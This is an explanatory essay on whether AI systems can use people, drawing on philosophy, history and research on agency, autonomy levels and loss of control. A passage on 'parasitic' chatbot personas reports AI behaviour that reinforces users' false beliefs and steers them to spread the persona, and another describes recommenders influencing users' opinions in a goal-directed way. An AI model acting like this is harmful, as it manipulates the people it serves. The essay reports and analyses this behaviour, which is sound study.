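# Humans using AI and AI using humans: whether the boundary is a matter of degree or of kind

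## What it means to use AI or to be used by it

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems much as they use other tools, to do sums, find a route or draft a letter. Some AI systems also arrange what people do. A ranking algorithm orders the news that a reader sees, and a dispatch algorithm offers a driver one job rather than another, at a price the driver did not set. A student with a calculator is clearly the user, but it is less clear who is using whom when an app sends a driver across town. Writers on technology disagree about whether the two relations differ only in degree or whether at some point it becomes right to say that the AI is using people.

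### Six cases

The cases below run from a plain tool to a program that hires.

| Case | Who sets the goal | Who or what chooses the steps | Who can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator | The person with a sum to do | The person picks the operations and the device carries them out | The person, at any key |
| Turn-by-turn navigation | The driver, who enters a destination | The software, which computes the route | The driver, who can ignore any turn |
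| A ranked news feed | The reader wants news or amusement; the company sets what the ranking maximises | The algorithm orders the posts and the reader picks among them | The reader can close the app; the company can change the ranking |
| A chatbot whose advice a person follows word for word | The person, at least at the start | The chatbot | The person, who could disregard any answer |
| A ride-hailing app that assigns and prices work | The passenger wants a trip; the company sets what matching and pricing aim at | The app, which picks the driver and the fare | The passenger can cancel; the driver can log off and lose the income; the company can suspend either |
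| An AI agent that posts a paid task for a person | Presumably whoever set the agent running | The agent writes the task and its conditions; the worker does it | The worker can refuse; whoever runs the agent can shut it down |

Some of these entries leave out a choice that the software's maker has already made. The driver with navigation chooses the destination and lets the software choose the turns, but the maker has decided what counts as a good route, usually the quickest. A driver who would have preferred the coast road gets the motorway unless they ask.

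The feed involves two parties whose goals can conflict. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *HumanAgencyBench*, a set of tests of how far chatbots support people's ability to run their own lives, that feeds built to maximise engagement lead people to scroll for longer than they intended. They do so even though one tap would close the feed, so "can stop" has to cover both having the button and being likely to press it.

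The same team tested something close to the chatbot case. A simulated user asks a chatbot to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. In early trials the chatbots consistently handed the decision back, so the team added reasons for the chatbot to decide, such as the user's stress. Sturgeon and colleagues still mark a chatbot down for deciding because, in their view, the user is then less fully the source of their own actions.

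The newest case is the agent that posts a task. Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the online marketplace RentAHuman on 1 February 2026 so that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could hire people. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, people list their skills and hourly rates there and take on jobs that software cannot do, such as making deliveries, taking photographs or attending events. It is unclear how many of the employers are really agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited a snapshot of public listings from 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of the 779 that advertised a task for a worker, 676 were labelled as coming from a human, 72 (about 9%) from an agent or bot, and 31 from "other". The 72 agent or bot listings came from only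 20 displayed names. Users or platforms supply the labels, which cannot show who designed a task, supervised it or benefited from it, so the table says "presumably". A person may have written every word of an agent's listing, or may have given the agent a budget and a broad aim and left it to work alone.

### Use, control, reliance, dependence

The complaints "the app controls me", "I depend on it" and "it uses me" describe different things, though people use them almost interchangeably in ordinary talk.

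To use something or someone is to employ it as a means to an end. This need not be sinister. A passenger uses a driver to get home, and the driver uses the passenger to earn a fare. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations*, an essay prompted by recent AI, observes that people have always treated other people as tools, with examples from ancient slavery to delivery services. But use requires an end, and whether an algorithm has any ends is disputed.

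Control is the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. A person can lose the reliability, as when their navigation keeps failing, or hand over the goal-setting, as when they ask a chatbot what they ought to want and then get it. This definition is close to what Sturgeon and colleagues mean by human agency, the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment, but it adds that those actions should usually succeed.

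Reliance is how often a person acts on what an AI says or does. Dependence is how much worse a person or organisation would do if they lost the AI. In algorithmic structuring, an algorithm arranges what people see, which options they have, what they are asked to do and what they are rewarded for.

A person can depend on a tool that does not control them. A bookkeeper who has forgotten long division would do far worse without a calculator, but the calculator does not set goals for the bookkeeper or steer them. Dependence also differs from reliance. A commuter who obeys every navigation instruction on a road they know by heart relies on the navigation completely, but would lose almost nothing if it went dead. A ride-hailing driver who turns down most of the jobs on offer, but has no other income, rarely relies on the app's proposals but depends a great deal on the app.

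Structuring can be heavy even where there is little reliance. A feed gives no advice, and a reader may disagree with every post in it but still spend the evening on the topics that the ranking put at the top. On RentAHuman, the structuring is visible in the listing, which sets the task, the pay and the proof required. YeckehZaare found that 48.5% of the 779 task listings required some action in the physical world and 37.1% asked for a photograph as proof. But a listing is also an example of use without much control, since the requester wants to use a stranger as a means but may get no takers, or a useless photograph.

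Each of these words describes a device in relation to the person using it. The essay on human-technology relations uses cars as an example. A mechanic who restores old hot rods understands how each part works, and the car extends the mechanic's skill. Most drivers know only that pressing the pedal makes the car go faster. The six cases also depend on the user. A lawyer who checks each of a chatbot's answers has a different relation to it than a person who follows it word for word.

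### Three answers, and three questions people run together

On a gradient account, AI using humans differs from humans using AI only in degree. A person supplies a smaller share of the goals and steps when using a ride-hailing app than when using a calculator, but no point between the two marks a change in kind. A categorical account holds that the two relations are separated by a condition that a system either meets or doesn't. An obvious candidate is having goals of its own. On this view, until a system meets the condition, people are using it, or using other people through it, however much it arranges. A threshold account accepts that the underlying quantities vary smoothly but holds that the relation changes abruptly at some value, as water warms gradually and then boils.

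Much of the public argument assumes that the boundary is a matter of kind. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said in an interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025) quotes and rejects this remark in *AI is not an agent*, arguing that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on and correct itself. Because machines currently cannot do this, Margaryan concludes that AI is a tool and that people should keep it firmly under their own control. Both writers assume a line between tools and agents, but they disagree about which side AI falls on. Yet Margaryan ends by warning against becoming too dependent on these tools, and dependence is a matter of degree. If enough dependence could deprive people of their autonomy while AI remained a tool, then the distinction between tool and agent is not the only one that matters.

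It helps to ask separately whether the underlying facts vary smoothly, whether our words for them are vague, and whether a rule should set a boundary anyway.

Growing up shows that gradual facts, a vague word and a sharp rule can coexist without contradiction. A child matures by small steps, and nobody can name the day on which the word "adult" begins to apply. The law still picks a birthday, because polling stations and courts need one.

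People arguing about AI often wrongly infer one of these from another. The vagueness of "being used" doesn't show that the calculator and the ride-hailing app stand in the same relation to people, just as the vagueness of "tall" doesn't show that nobody is tall. A line drawn by statute doesn't show that something in the world changes there, since a car at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 49. Gradual differences don't make every rule pointless either. A legislator who fully accepts the gradient account can still want a fixed point beyond which a person must sign off on a decision.

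The gradient, categorical and threshold accounts answer the factual question. Linguistic intuition, the existence of a law, and the naming of kinds will not decide between them. For example, the essay on human-technology relations distinguishes three types: instruments that extend a skill, devices that deliver a result by hidden means, and companions that stand in for a person. But it places all three along a continuum from thing to person.

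### Where the idea of a reversal comes from

The idea that a tool might come to use its user is older than computers. Three writers developed the versions that people still repeat, and each thought that something different had been reversed.

For Karl Marx, the difference between using a tool and being used by a machine was where the movement starts. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), he writes that a worker uses a tool in handicraft, whereas in the factory "the machine makes use of him." The craftsman moves the hand tool, but the factory worker must follow the movements of an engine-driven machine and has to learn from childhood to keep its pace. The skill of handling the tool passes from the worker to the machine. Because the motion no longer starts with the worker, the owner can replace one worker with another at any time without interrupting production.

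Marx argues that under capitalism the instruments of labour always employ the worker, because the purpose of the work is the owner's profit, and that the factory first gives this inversion a technical and tangible form. Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system, described the factory both as a body of cooperating workers tending a set of machines and as a vast automaton in charge of workers who are merely its conscious organs. Marx comments that the first description could fit any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits its use by capital. The worker's helpless dependence on the factory is therefore dependence on the capitalist rather than on the machine itself. Later in the chapter, Marx adds that machinery considered alone shortens hours and lightens labour, but does the reverse in the service of capital. In the terms above, the machine structures the work and the worker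 is a means to the owner's end, and nearly the same is true of the ride-hailing app.

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, describes people coming to serve their machines. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life beside the animals and plants. People breed, feed and mend these machines, and he predicts that man will in time be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and probably quite comfortable. He writes that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them." He proposes destroying every machine at once, and takes any reply that this is impossible as proof that the servitude has begun.

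That last step is weak, for a reason found in Butler's own letter in *The Press*. He remarks that if all the animals in Great Britain died and no trade could replace them, the loss of human life would be fearful. People cannot do without livestock, yet nobody concludes that livestock control people. Likewise, being unable to give up machines shows that people depend on them, but not who controls whom. Butler's better evidence is the number of people who spend their working lives tending machines, though this raises Marx's question of who pays them to do it.

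Nine years later Butler gave a longer version to an imaginary author in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, this author asks where consciousness begins and ends: "Who can draw the line? Who can draw any line?" If nobody can, he reasons, the steam engine may already have a kind of consciousness, and nothing guarantees that its descendants won't have more. The argument uses the vagueness of the word "consciousness" to question whether there is a boundary in the facts. He later answers the objection that machines exist only to serve by saying that a servant can become a master through steps too small to notice, which means the reversal happens at no particular moment.

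*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) starts from what North had called "mechanically extended man", a system in which the human operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, while the machinery extended first the arm and then the eye. Licklider argued that in some large information and control systems these roles had reversed. Engineers had tried to automate everything and fallen short, so the remaining operators mostly did what had proved infeasible to automate. They were there "more to help than to be helped", and he suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines". Humans were now making up for the machines' shortcomings, rather than the reverse. RentAHuman's homepage, as quoted by Built In, advertises the same arrangement: "AI can't touch grass. You can."

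Licklider qualified the claim in a way that later versions tend to omit. He noted that any man-made system is meant to help somebody, who may be outside the system. If we consider only the operator and the console, the person serves the machine, but if we include the commander or customer for whom the system runs, one group of people is using another group together with a machine. Licklider hoped instead for a partnership, which he called symbiosis, in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. He added that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

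## Whether an algorithm can use people at all

Licklider looked past the operator at the console to the commander or customer whom the system served. The same reasoning gives a general argument that AI never uses anyone. Only something with goals can use something else. A hammer has no goals, so it cannot use the carpenter, and if AI systems have no goals either, they cannot use people. So whenever an AI seems to be using someone, another person must be using them through it.

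### Looking for the person behind the machine

Margaryan requires that an agent be able to reflect on what it does, which supports the premise about machines. Margaryan complains that those who describe AI as humanity's competitor take agency away from individuals and give it to machines, or "more accurately" to the people who design and control them. The essay also cites critics who say that a machine cannot collaborate with a person, because collaborators need comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility. A machine without those capacities presumably could not exploit a person either.

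The argument works well for the ranked feed. The company needs readers' time to sell advertising, and it trains the ranking to obtain that time. Its managers can state this goal, defend it or drop it. A reader who loses an evening to the feed has helped the company earn revenue. Saying that the algorithm also used her doesn't identify anyone else who used her, and it might even shift blame away from the managers.

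But a company is not a person either. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) argue that corporations pursue goals of their own, which do not reduce to their members' goals. A corporation has no unified psyche, yet it can outlive everyone in it, own property that none of them owns and pay a fine as a unit. Anyone who says that the firm uses the reader must therefore either accept that something without a mind can have ends or explain whose ends the firm is serving. The second is difficult because the engineer may only want a promotion, and a pensioner whose fund holds the firm's shares may never have heard of the feed.

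The agent that posts a paid task is a harder case for the argument. Suppose an owner gives an agent a budget and tells it to find out whether a rival's shops are busy, and the agent pays a stranger to photograph the queue. The photographs serve the owner's end, but the owner never decided to employ a person and may never learn that one was involved. Chai and Railton write that, for now, people mostly set the end goals of AI agents, while the systems form the sub-goals and plans. In their example, an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket checks showtimes, reviews and the user's past preferences without being told to.

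Anyone who orders a parcel uses a warehouse picker they know nothing about. But a manager chose to put a person in that job, whereas in the shop queue case nobody chose a person as the means unless the agent did. A defender of the tool view can say that the owner delegated the choice to the agent, much as a householder delegates control of the boiler to a thermostat. That keeps the owner answerable for what happens to the stranger, but it doesn't explain why an agent that compares ways to reach a goal and picks a human being as the cheapest isn't using that person.

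### A causal test for ends

The functional reply is that whether a system has an end depends on how its behaviour is organised, whatever it is or isn't like on the inside. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turned this idea into an experimental test. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they act, if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

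The simplest example is a mouse on three squares of ice. It starts in the middle and tries to go left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts heading left. The test separates ordinary variables, such as where the mouse ends up on one occasion, from "mechanisms", the standing rules that produce them, such as how slippery the ice is. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and checks whether the mouse's policy changes.

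The same procedure applies to a recommender trained to maximise watch time. To keep the model as small as the mouse's, suppose that a recommended video changes the viewer's state of mind, and that this state alone determines how long the viewer stays. The test has four steps.

1. Change how videos affect viewers, and train the system again. Perhaps angry videos used to agitate people and now bore them. If the new policy recommends different videos, it depends on how viewers react.
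2. Change how a viewer's state turns into minutes, so that calm viewers now stay longer than agitated ones. If training again produces a different policy, it depends on what earns watch time.
3. Disconnect the recommendations, so that viewers get random videos whatever the system selects. If the policy stops responding to the changes in the first two steps, it had been responding because of its effects on viewers. The recommendation then counts as a decision.
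4. Reconnect the recommendations but fix everyone's watch time at an hour. If the policy no longer responds to how videos affect viewers, their state of mind mattered only as a route to watch time. Watch time leads to nothing further in this model, so it counts as the goal, or "utility".

A watch-time recommender should pass all four steps if its training works properly. By this test, the viewer's state of mind is to the recommender roughly what the mouse's position is to the mouse. Each is something to change in order to achieve something else, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a means.

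In a related case, Tom Everitt and others had suggested training a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on actual clicks, and had argued that such a system would have no incentive to shift people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past data about how people responded to recommendations, then a change in how opinions shift will change the predicted clicks and, through them, the recommender's policy. They interpret this as influencing the human in a goal-directed way. This is a worked example, not an experiment on a live platform, where changing how millions of people react to videos would be very difficult.

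What this test shows about ends depends on what counts as the system. A thermostat alone fails, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues similarly count a recommender's training process as an agent but in general not the finished policy, which no longer adapts once training stops. The tool view gets some support from the thermostat, where all the adapting happens in the designers' heads, but less from the recommender, which can learn during training, without any engineer noticing, that angry videos hold attention. The task-posting agent may not even need retraining to adapt. If it can read a message saying that a public webcam now covers the shop, it would probably cancel the photographs.

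The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the true goal is missing from the model, whatever leads directly to it will be labelled the goal instead. Watch time may look like the goal only because advertising revenue is missing. To test whose ends the feed serves, suppose that minutes watched stopped earning money. The company would soon stop training for minutes, so for the company they are a means. The training algorithm, left running alone, would go on maximising them. Each description is correct for the system it describes, so we can use the functional test to attribute an end to the algorithm without denying that the company has one too.

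*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, but objects that the earlier test sorts systems into agents and non-agents with nothing in between, and that the experimenter must label the mechanisms by hand. Its alternative follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. For each level of success at a given goal, the method constructs a model that behaves as randomly as possible while achieving that level. It then finds which of these models best predicts what the system does and scores the prediction against blind guessing.

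A mouse can go one of two ways, and one of them leads to cheese. If it moves at random, it scores 0. If it always goes to the cheese, it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. This score is the difference between the average log-probability of the best model's predictions of its moves, −0.50, and that of guessing, −0.69.

If having ends is a matter of degree, measured by scores like 0.19, a categorical account that relies on ends needs a threshold, and the measure provides no obvious one. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so a recommender choosing among a million videos could score far higher than a mouse that always finds the cheese. A system that reliably avoids the cheese also scores as high as one that reliably finds it, since both results are equally unlikely to be accidents.

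The functional tests show that a recommender's behaviour is organised around an outcome and that people's reactions are among the means to it. They do not show that the recommender wants anything, or could reconsider whether watch time is worth maximising. Whether it can be said to "use" people depends on whether having an end requires being able to reflect on it.

### Agents in some respects

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook argues that these systems are neither traditional tools nor full agents. Crook gives each system an "agential profile" instead of a single verdict, rating it on eight dimensions drawn from philosophy, biology, psychology and AI research. The ratings are rough judgements rather than measurements. Crook's main example is a recommender that engineers have trained by trial and error to maximise watch time.

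| Dimension | What it means | Watch-time recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about particular outcomes in varied conditions | High |
| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High |
| Learning | Changing behaviour with experience | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Fitting behaviour to the context | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without a prompt | Low to moderate |
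| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on goals and reasons | Very low |
| Embodiment | Having a body in an environment | Very low |

Margaryan and the functionalists disagree largely about which rows matter. Margaryan's definition relies on reflexivity, where the recommender ranks near the bottom. The causal test is based on goal-directedness and adaptation, where the recommender does well.

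Chai and Railton use a similar scheme with seven capacities: representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and doing all of this without outside control. They call a sponge larva a low-profile agent because it can swim towards light and find a place on the reef to settle, and they also count a robot vacuum cleaner as one. They also describe "smart glasses" that guide the wearer through a task. The software monitors the work, gives instructions and adjusts them to the results, while the wearer carries them out. The wearer wants the task done, so this is still a person using a tool, even though the software directs every movement. Software can therefore pursue a goal through a person's actions without using that person.

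Crook adds an explanation of how an unusual profile could hurt people. We spot agents by superficial signs such as a body and self-propelled movement, but an agent is hard to deal with partly because it can learn, adapt and pursue goals. A runner who meets a growling dog recognises an agent with its own preferences and changes course, while a viewer who opens a video app sees a list of videos and takes no such care.

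Crook says that the profile helps to explain a harm only under four conditions. The person must suffer from acting against her "higher-order goals", the ones she would endorse on reflection, such as her health or career. The system must be adversarial, which for Crook means that it behaves as if it were maximising something whose value depends on her acting against those goals. The harm must depend on the system's agent-like abilities, and also on her failure to recognise the system as an agent. Because the system only has to behave as if it had this aim, nothing in the software needs to represent her goals, and nobody needs to have meant her any harm.

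Crook's test case is compulsive use of digital platforms. Many users report spending more time on them than they would like, which supports the condition about higher-order goals. It is less clear that the feed is adversarial. A company that earns money by the minute earns the same whether or not viewers regret the time, so the same feed would be adversarial towards those who regret it and harmless to those who don't. Crook partly accepts this, allowing that the condition holds only where the extra use goes against the user's own goals.

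Crook supports the role of agent-like abilities with a 2018 study by Hasan and colleagues that linked the use of recommender systems to excessive viewing on video sites. The link fits the explanation, but a cleaner test would compare a learned, personalised ranking with something inert, such as a fixed list of popular videos. The evidence is weakest for recognition. Some studies have found that people respond differently to a system depending on how experimenters describe it, which Crook calls merely suggestive. An experiment could test this fairly easily by telling some users that the feed is pursuing a goal and checking whether they log off sooner. If they don't, the profile as a whole explains little about compulsive use, though the system's learning and goal-directedness might still explain much of it.

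### Exploitation without a mind

A tapeworm has no plans for its host, but biologists still say that it exploits the host, because it benefits from the relationship and the host is harmed. On this view, whether a feed's algorithm uses people depends on who benefits and who is harmed, not on whether there is a mind behind it.

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks apply the idea to smartphones. ANU's *Smartphones*, an Australian National University statement about their research, describes users and phones as "at least some of the time, akin to hosts and their parasites". Brown and Brooks compare the phone to the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheats by biting its client. The client can chase the cheat away or stop coming, and this policing keeps the arrangement useful to both. Brown says that policing requires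 the ability to detect exploitation and respond to it, and that phones make both difficult because the exploitation is often hidden and people have handed over tasks such as memory and navigation. In *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks conclude that individuals are "outgunned" by what technology companies know about them, and they favour collective limits such as Australia's ban on social media for children.

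The comparison explains how a helpful tool can become exploitative without becoming a different kind of thing. It does less to show that the phone itself is the exploiter. A tapeworm gains offspring, and natural selection explains why it is good at getting them, but a phone gains nothing. Downes, a writer on online learning, quotes a statement in the researchers' paper that a phone's activity reflects, at least in part, the goals of the companies behind it. If so, the parasite is the company, and Brown and Brooks's position is close to the tool view, though it better explains why users fail to defend themselves.

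Chatbot personas might be a purer case. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a LessWrong post, describes personas that emerge in long conversations with a chatbot and seem to lead users to spread them. Users post "seeds", text that can bring up a similar persona in someone else's chat. Lopez reports that ChatGPT 4o started the vast majority of cases, that most large models could then keep a persona going, and that the AI often guided its user in setting the persona up with another provider. Lopez regards the persona as the agent and the language model as more like its habitat, and considers most of these personas parasites, mainly because they reinforce the user's false beliefs. No company obviously profits when a user moves a persona to a competitor, so here, unlike with the phone, the beneficiary might be the text pattern itself, in the sense that more copies of it exist.

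The evidence for this is weak. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of possible accounts on Reddit and a few other sites, which makes a fair case that the pattern exists. But this method missed people who talked to such a persona and never posted about it, so the collection was bound to be full of users who spread their personas. It cannot show how common the pattern is or how often a persona leads to any posting at all. It also cannot distinguish users whom a persona induced to spread it from users who wanted an audience and prompted the chatbot accordingly, or who were role-playing. Lopez found almost nothing of the kind before January 2025, although ChatGPT 4o had been out since May 2024. Either a change in the product or a fashion among users could explain that. The large share of cases that began with ChatGPT 4o means little unless we know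 how many people were using each model.

*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, asks what the parasite view would predict and concedes that the analogy fails in important ways. It also distinguishes a persona's intent from the fitness of the pattern. A persona might express only goodwill and still spread while harming its users, if versions that happen to prompt more posting leave more copies. One could test this by planting seeds that differ only in whether they ask to be shared and counting the copies. If the seeds that ask were copied more, that would support selection without intent, which also bears on whether people and AI systems could form a single evolutionary unit.

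### Means and mere means

A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* argues that whether a persona is a parasite doesn't depend on whether its users consent or act out of kindness. That seems right in the biological sense, since a tapeworm does the same thing whatever its host thinks of it. But consent matters a great deal in deciding whether anyone has been wronged.

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we may treat people as means, as we do when we hire a taxi, but not merely as means, without also treating them as beings with ends of their own. His example is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. An honest borrower also uses the lender as a means, but the lender knows the plan and can refuse it. The false promise works only because it hides the plan from the lender, who therefore has no chance to agree to it. Kant's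 readers still argue about whether the test is actual consent, possible consent or a shared purpose, but the false promise fails all three tests and hiring a taxi passes them.

A worker who accepts a task from an AI agent, knowing what it involves and what it pays, is a means to somebody's end but may have no complaint. But if the task is to photograph a house and the photographs are secretly for a burglar, the worker has been deceived into helping with a robbery they would have refused to join. The concealment makes this wrong, and it would be just as wrong if a person had written the listing. The same test applies to the feed. A reader who understands how the ranking works and is happy with how she spent her evening has been useful to the company without being merely used. A reader who would stop if she could see what the ranking exploits has a stronger complaint, which can be described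 in terms of Crook's higher-order goals.

Kant addressed his rule to beings who can act on principles. A recommender that cannot reflect on what it is doing can neither obey the rule nor break it, so even if it uses people, it does not itself wrong them, and any complaint has to go to the people who built or deployed it. People can also be wronged without being used, as when a speeding driver hits a pedestrian.

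### Which accounts need an AI with ends

A categorical account that draws the line at having ends counts an AI as using people only if the AI has ends, which depends on what "ends" means. If ends require reflection, recommenders are tools, and Margaryan is right about them. If the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues test for is enough, a recommender that keeps retraining on its viewers' behaviour already crosses the line, and so does much ordinary software. A categorical account can also draw the line at another condition, such as whether a person can still override the system, and then it needs no view about ends.

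A gradient account can treat ends as one more thing that varies, as MacDermott and Crook do, or it can leave them out and rely instead on how much the system arranges. Threshold accounts based on dependence or structuring don't need ends either. A city's drivers could reach the point where they can no longer manage without a dispatch app, whether the app serves its own ends, its owner's or nobody's in particular.

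Control is a more awkward concept because it includes the ability to set goals, so saying that an AI has gained control implies that it has goals, at least in a functional sense. To judge whether a person has lost control, we only need to know that person's goals and how often they are still achieved.

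## Control as a matter of degree, and how to measure it

The view that the boundary is a matter of degree needs something that varies by degree, usually control, but it doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. A person who follows a chatbot word for word supposedly has less control than a person with a calculator, and a driver who works for an app perhaps has less still. Since the 1970s, engineers have graded machines by how much they leave to people. Other researchers define control by whether people achieve what they set out to do, or calculate a person's share in decisions from records of what the person and the machine did. These methods can produce different results for the same person.

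### Levels, functions and roles

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of a company's own AI agents, traces graded automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 for people operating undersea equipment remotely. At the lowest level, the operator decides without help. As the levels rise, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then carries out its recommendation once the operator approves. Above that, it acts unless the operator stops it in time, and at the highest level it decides and acts alone.

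A single number for how automated a job is hides the differences between its parts. A smoke alarm detects smoke unaided, but people still have to decide whether to leave the building and then walk out. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the job into four functions instead. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) lists them as acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Designers can automate each function separately, from not at all to completely.

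In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an AI agent's autonomy on five levels, according to the role it leaves to its user. In their example, a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. The same agent, with the same tools, could handle this request at any of the five levels.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
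|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes on part of the work | Edits the plan, does the rest and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for the user's preferences | Gives advice, pauses the agent or asks for changes, but may be unable to take over |
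| Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approves or refuses |
| Observer | Does everything | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from what the agent is able to do. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many powerful tools may consult its user before each step. If this is right, people need not lose control of AI systems just because the systems become more capable. But a role describes what the user is allowed to do, and it overstates the user's control if, as Feng and colleagues worry, approvers stop paying attention and accept whatever the agent proposes.

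The labels are also easy to misread because their meanings can differ between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium, presents several such scales side by side, including one in which the "consultant" is the AI, which a person calls in for help. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the person.

The table below shows where three of the six earlier cases fall on the four functions and the five roles. Its example of an agent that posts a paid task is the one that pays a stranger to photograph the queue at a rival's shop.

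| | Turn-by-turn navigation | Ride-hailing app | Agent that pays for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software | Software | The worker, with a camera |
| Analysing it | Software | Software | The agent |
| Deciding | The software proposes each turn and the driver can ignore it | The app picks the driver and the fare, and either side can only refuse | The agent |
| Acting | The driver | The driver | The agent, which reports to its owner |
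| Role of whoever made the request | Driver: operator or consultant | Passenger: approver | Owner: approver or observer |

Navigation software gathers the information and leaves the driving to a person. In the photograph example, a person gathers the information and the agent does nearly everything else. The agent is therefore more automated than the navigation software in acting, but less automated in gathering information. Ranking one above the other overall requires deciding how much each function matters.

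The five roles don't determine the order either. A driver using navigation software carries out every action, as an operator does, but the software does the planning, which Feng and colleagues associate with the consultant level. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) mentions a similar blurring in research on machines that guide people with impaired vision, where person and machine share control.

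A more serious difficulty is that the roles cover only the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever issues the initial request for an agent's services. The ride-hailing driver and the worker with the camera requested nothing, so the scale leaves out the people most likely to complain of being used. The definition does allow the user to be an AI, and Feng and colleagues note that an agent can be a user and be used at the same time, as when a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialist medical agent. But they have in mind services provided by software. If the definition covered human services too, an agent that posted a task would be the worker's user simply because it made the request, whether or not it had goals of its own.

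### Setting goals and getting them

The levels and functions measure how much work a person does, but someone who does very little may still get exactly what they want. For example, a passenger asleep in a taxi gathers no information, plans no route and does no driving, yet still gets home.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, base their account of control on what people want. They begin with the idea that control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, then add that the goals must be plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun would come up anyway. Someone who wants to win the lottery without cheating doesn't control the outcome either, because even a winner could not win reliably.

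Chin and colleagues distinguish the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" it uses to reach that goal. An entity can be a person, a company or a research community, and they would count an AI as one if its behaviour is goal-directed enough. In their running example, a delivery company wants parcels to arrive cheaply and on time, and its system consists of trucks, drivers, management and incentives. Each driver is also an entity, with goals such as finishing the route on schedule. So a person can be in control of their own goals while being part of another entity's system.

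On this account, being in control has four requirements.

The first is being able to set and reset goals. Larger goals lead to smaller ones, as wanting a job leads to writing a CV and sending it out. When a smaller goal fails, the entity has to be able to replace it. If snow closes a road, a delivery company must be able to reroute the parcels or accept that they will be late. A company that could only keep sending trucks towards the closed road would have lost some control, even though nobody was opposing it.

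The entity's system must also have a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and then senses what the action changed. A thermostat does this with a heater. The delivery company does it with tracking data, managers and instructions to drivers. The loop can fail at any stage, for instance if the tracking data arrive a day late.

A working loop is no use unless it has enough responses to deal with what its surroundings produce. Chin and colleagues take this requirement, known as requisite variety, from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. A heating system that copes with a mild winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and one that checks the temperature once a year will fail however powerful it is. Chin and colleagues add that a response counts only if the system will actually use it. If the installer has set a large boiler never to run at full power, it provides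 no more heat than a smaller one would.

Finally, the goals of the parts have to be aligned closely enough with the goals of the whole. Suppose the company pays a bonus for each parcel that a driver scans at the right address. A dishonest driver can scan the parcel, keep it and collect the bonus. Alignment matters only where a part's goals affect those of the whole, so a driver who wants to learn the guitar at weekends doesn't threaten the company. This requirement often conflicts with requisite variety, because drivers with more discretion can handle more surprises but also have more ways to work against the company.

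Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, because people set different goals. In ride-hailing, for example, the company may reliably get passengers collected within minutes while a driver, who still controls the steering and the brakes, cannot reliably earn a living wage. Someone who follows navigation directions gives up control over individual turns but may gain control over the larger goal of arriving on time. A delivery company can still deliver after losing one truck, but not after an earthquake stops most of its drivers. We therefore need to specify which goals we mean before we can say how much control a driver has.

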